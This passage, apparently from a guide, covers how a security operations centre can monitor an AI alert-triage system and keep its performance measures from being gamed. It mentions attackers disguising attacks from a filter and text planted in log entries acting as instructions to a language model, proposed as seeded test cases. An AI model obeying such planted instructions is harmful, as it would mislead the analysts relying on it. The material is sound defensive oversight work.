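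The survey describes drift detectors, which can catch unannounced changes by tracking an AI's predictions and raising an alarm when the pattern shifts. If the AI usually closes 85% of foreign-login alerts and one week closes 95%, a detector would raise an alarm. The alarm wouldn't show whether the AI had started closing alerts it shouldn't or more of the logins were legitimate, perhaps because sales staff were at a conference abroad, so it should lead to a review of recent closures.

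Attackers can also cause the change. Ndichu and colleagues warn that an attacker who understands a filter can make an attack look harmless to it, and that text planted in log entries can act as instructions to a language model. The SOC should include both among its seeded attacks. It should also have each grant of authority expire, perhaps after a year, in case a change goes unnoticed.

### How people may game the measures

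Any of these measures can stop working once somebody's pay or reputation depends on it. In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) gives the example of a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and starts grading students on how many they ask. The students ask more questions, including pointless ones, and may learn less. He recommends "pre-gaming", which means imagining, before adopting a measure, how people would exploit it.

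If managers expect analysts to override 3% of AI verdicts, an analyst who decides 100 alerts can meet the target by marking three harmless ones as malicious. Senior analysts then waste an hour and a half on them. Managers can detect this by counting correct and wrong overrides separately.

A target for fewer unnecessary escalations encourages analysts to close borderline cases, which raises missed escalations. A target for thorough reports leads analysts to write longer ones. The ten-minute limit in the reconstruction test discourages padding, because padding makes it harder for the second analyst to find the evidence in time.

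Managers and vendors can game measures too. They can mark awkward alerts as "undetermined" and leave them out of the total, or tune the AI until it passes the saved attacks. An allowance can also turn into a goal. Manheim reports that after flight crews' working hours were limited, airlines tried to keep crews as close to the limit as possible. A SOC with a 3-point margin may likewise come to feel entitled to lose 3 points of recall each time it updates the AI. To prevent this, it should measure every new version against the original baseline, not the previous version.

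Publishing several paired measures makes gaming harder, because the easiest way to improve one figure in a pair usually worsens the other. It also lets people outside the SOC see what the SOC gives up for speed. But Manheim points out that adding measures does nothing if people can exploit them all in the same way, just as testing more school subjects doesn't stop students from cheating. If the shift manager chose which closures to review, every error figure on the scorecard would be suspect. The pairs also need to stay separate, because in a single combined score a fast closing time could offset missed attacks.

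The alternative is to use some measures only for diagnosis and attach no rewards to them. Manheim suggests a manager can use such figures to find who is struggling and who could mentor them. The NCSC advises keeping ticket counts away from outsiders and perhaps from analysts. This removes most of the reason to cheat, but only if managers keep their word. Manheim describes a British reading test that experts designed to identify children who needed help, but it soon became a way of grading teachers and schools.

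Keeping a measure secret is a weaker protection, because people work out what it contains and may reasonably object to being judged by it. A SOC can avoid most of that objection by telling analysts that it seeds cases and reviews random closures, and keeping secret only which cases it chooses.

The two approaches suit different figures. The invented SOC publishes its four pairs of figures for the whole team to both the security chief and the analysts. It keeps each analyst's override rate, review times and report lengths for coaching and does not base bonuses on them.
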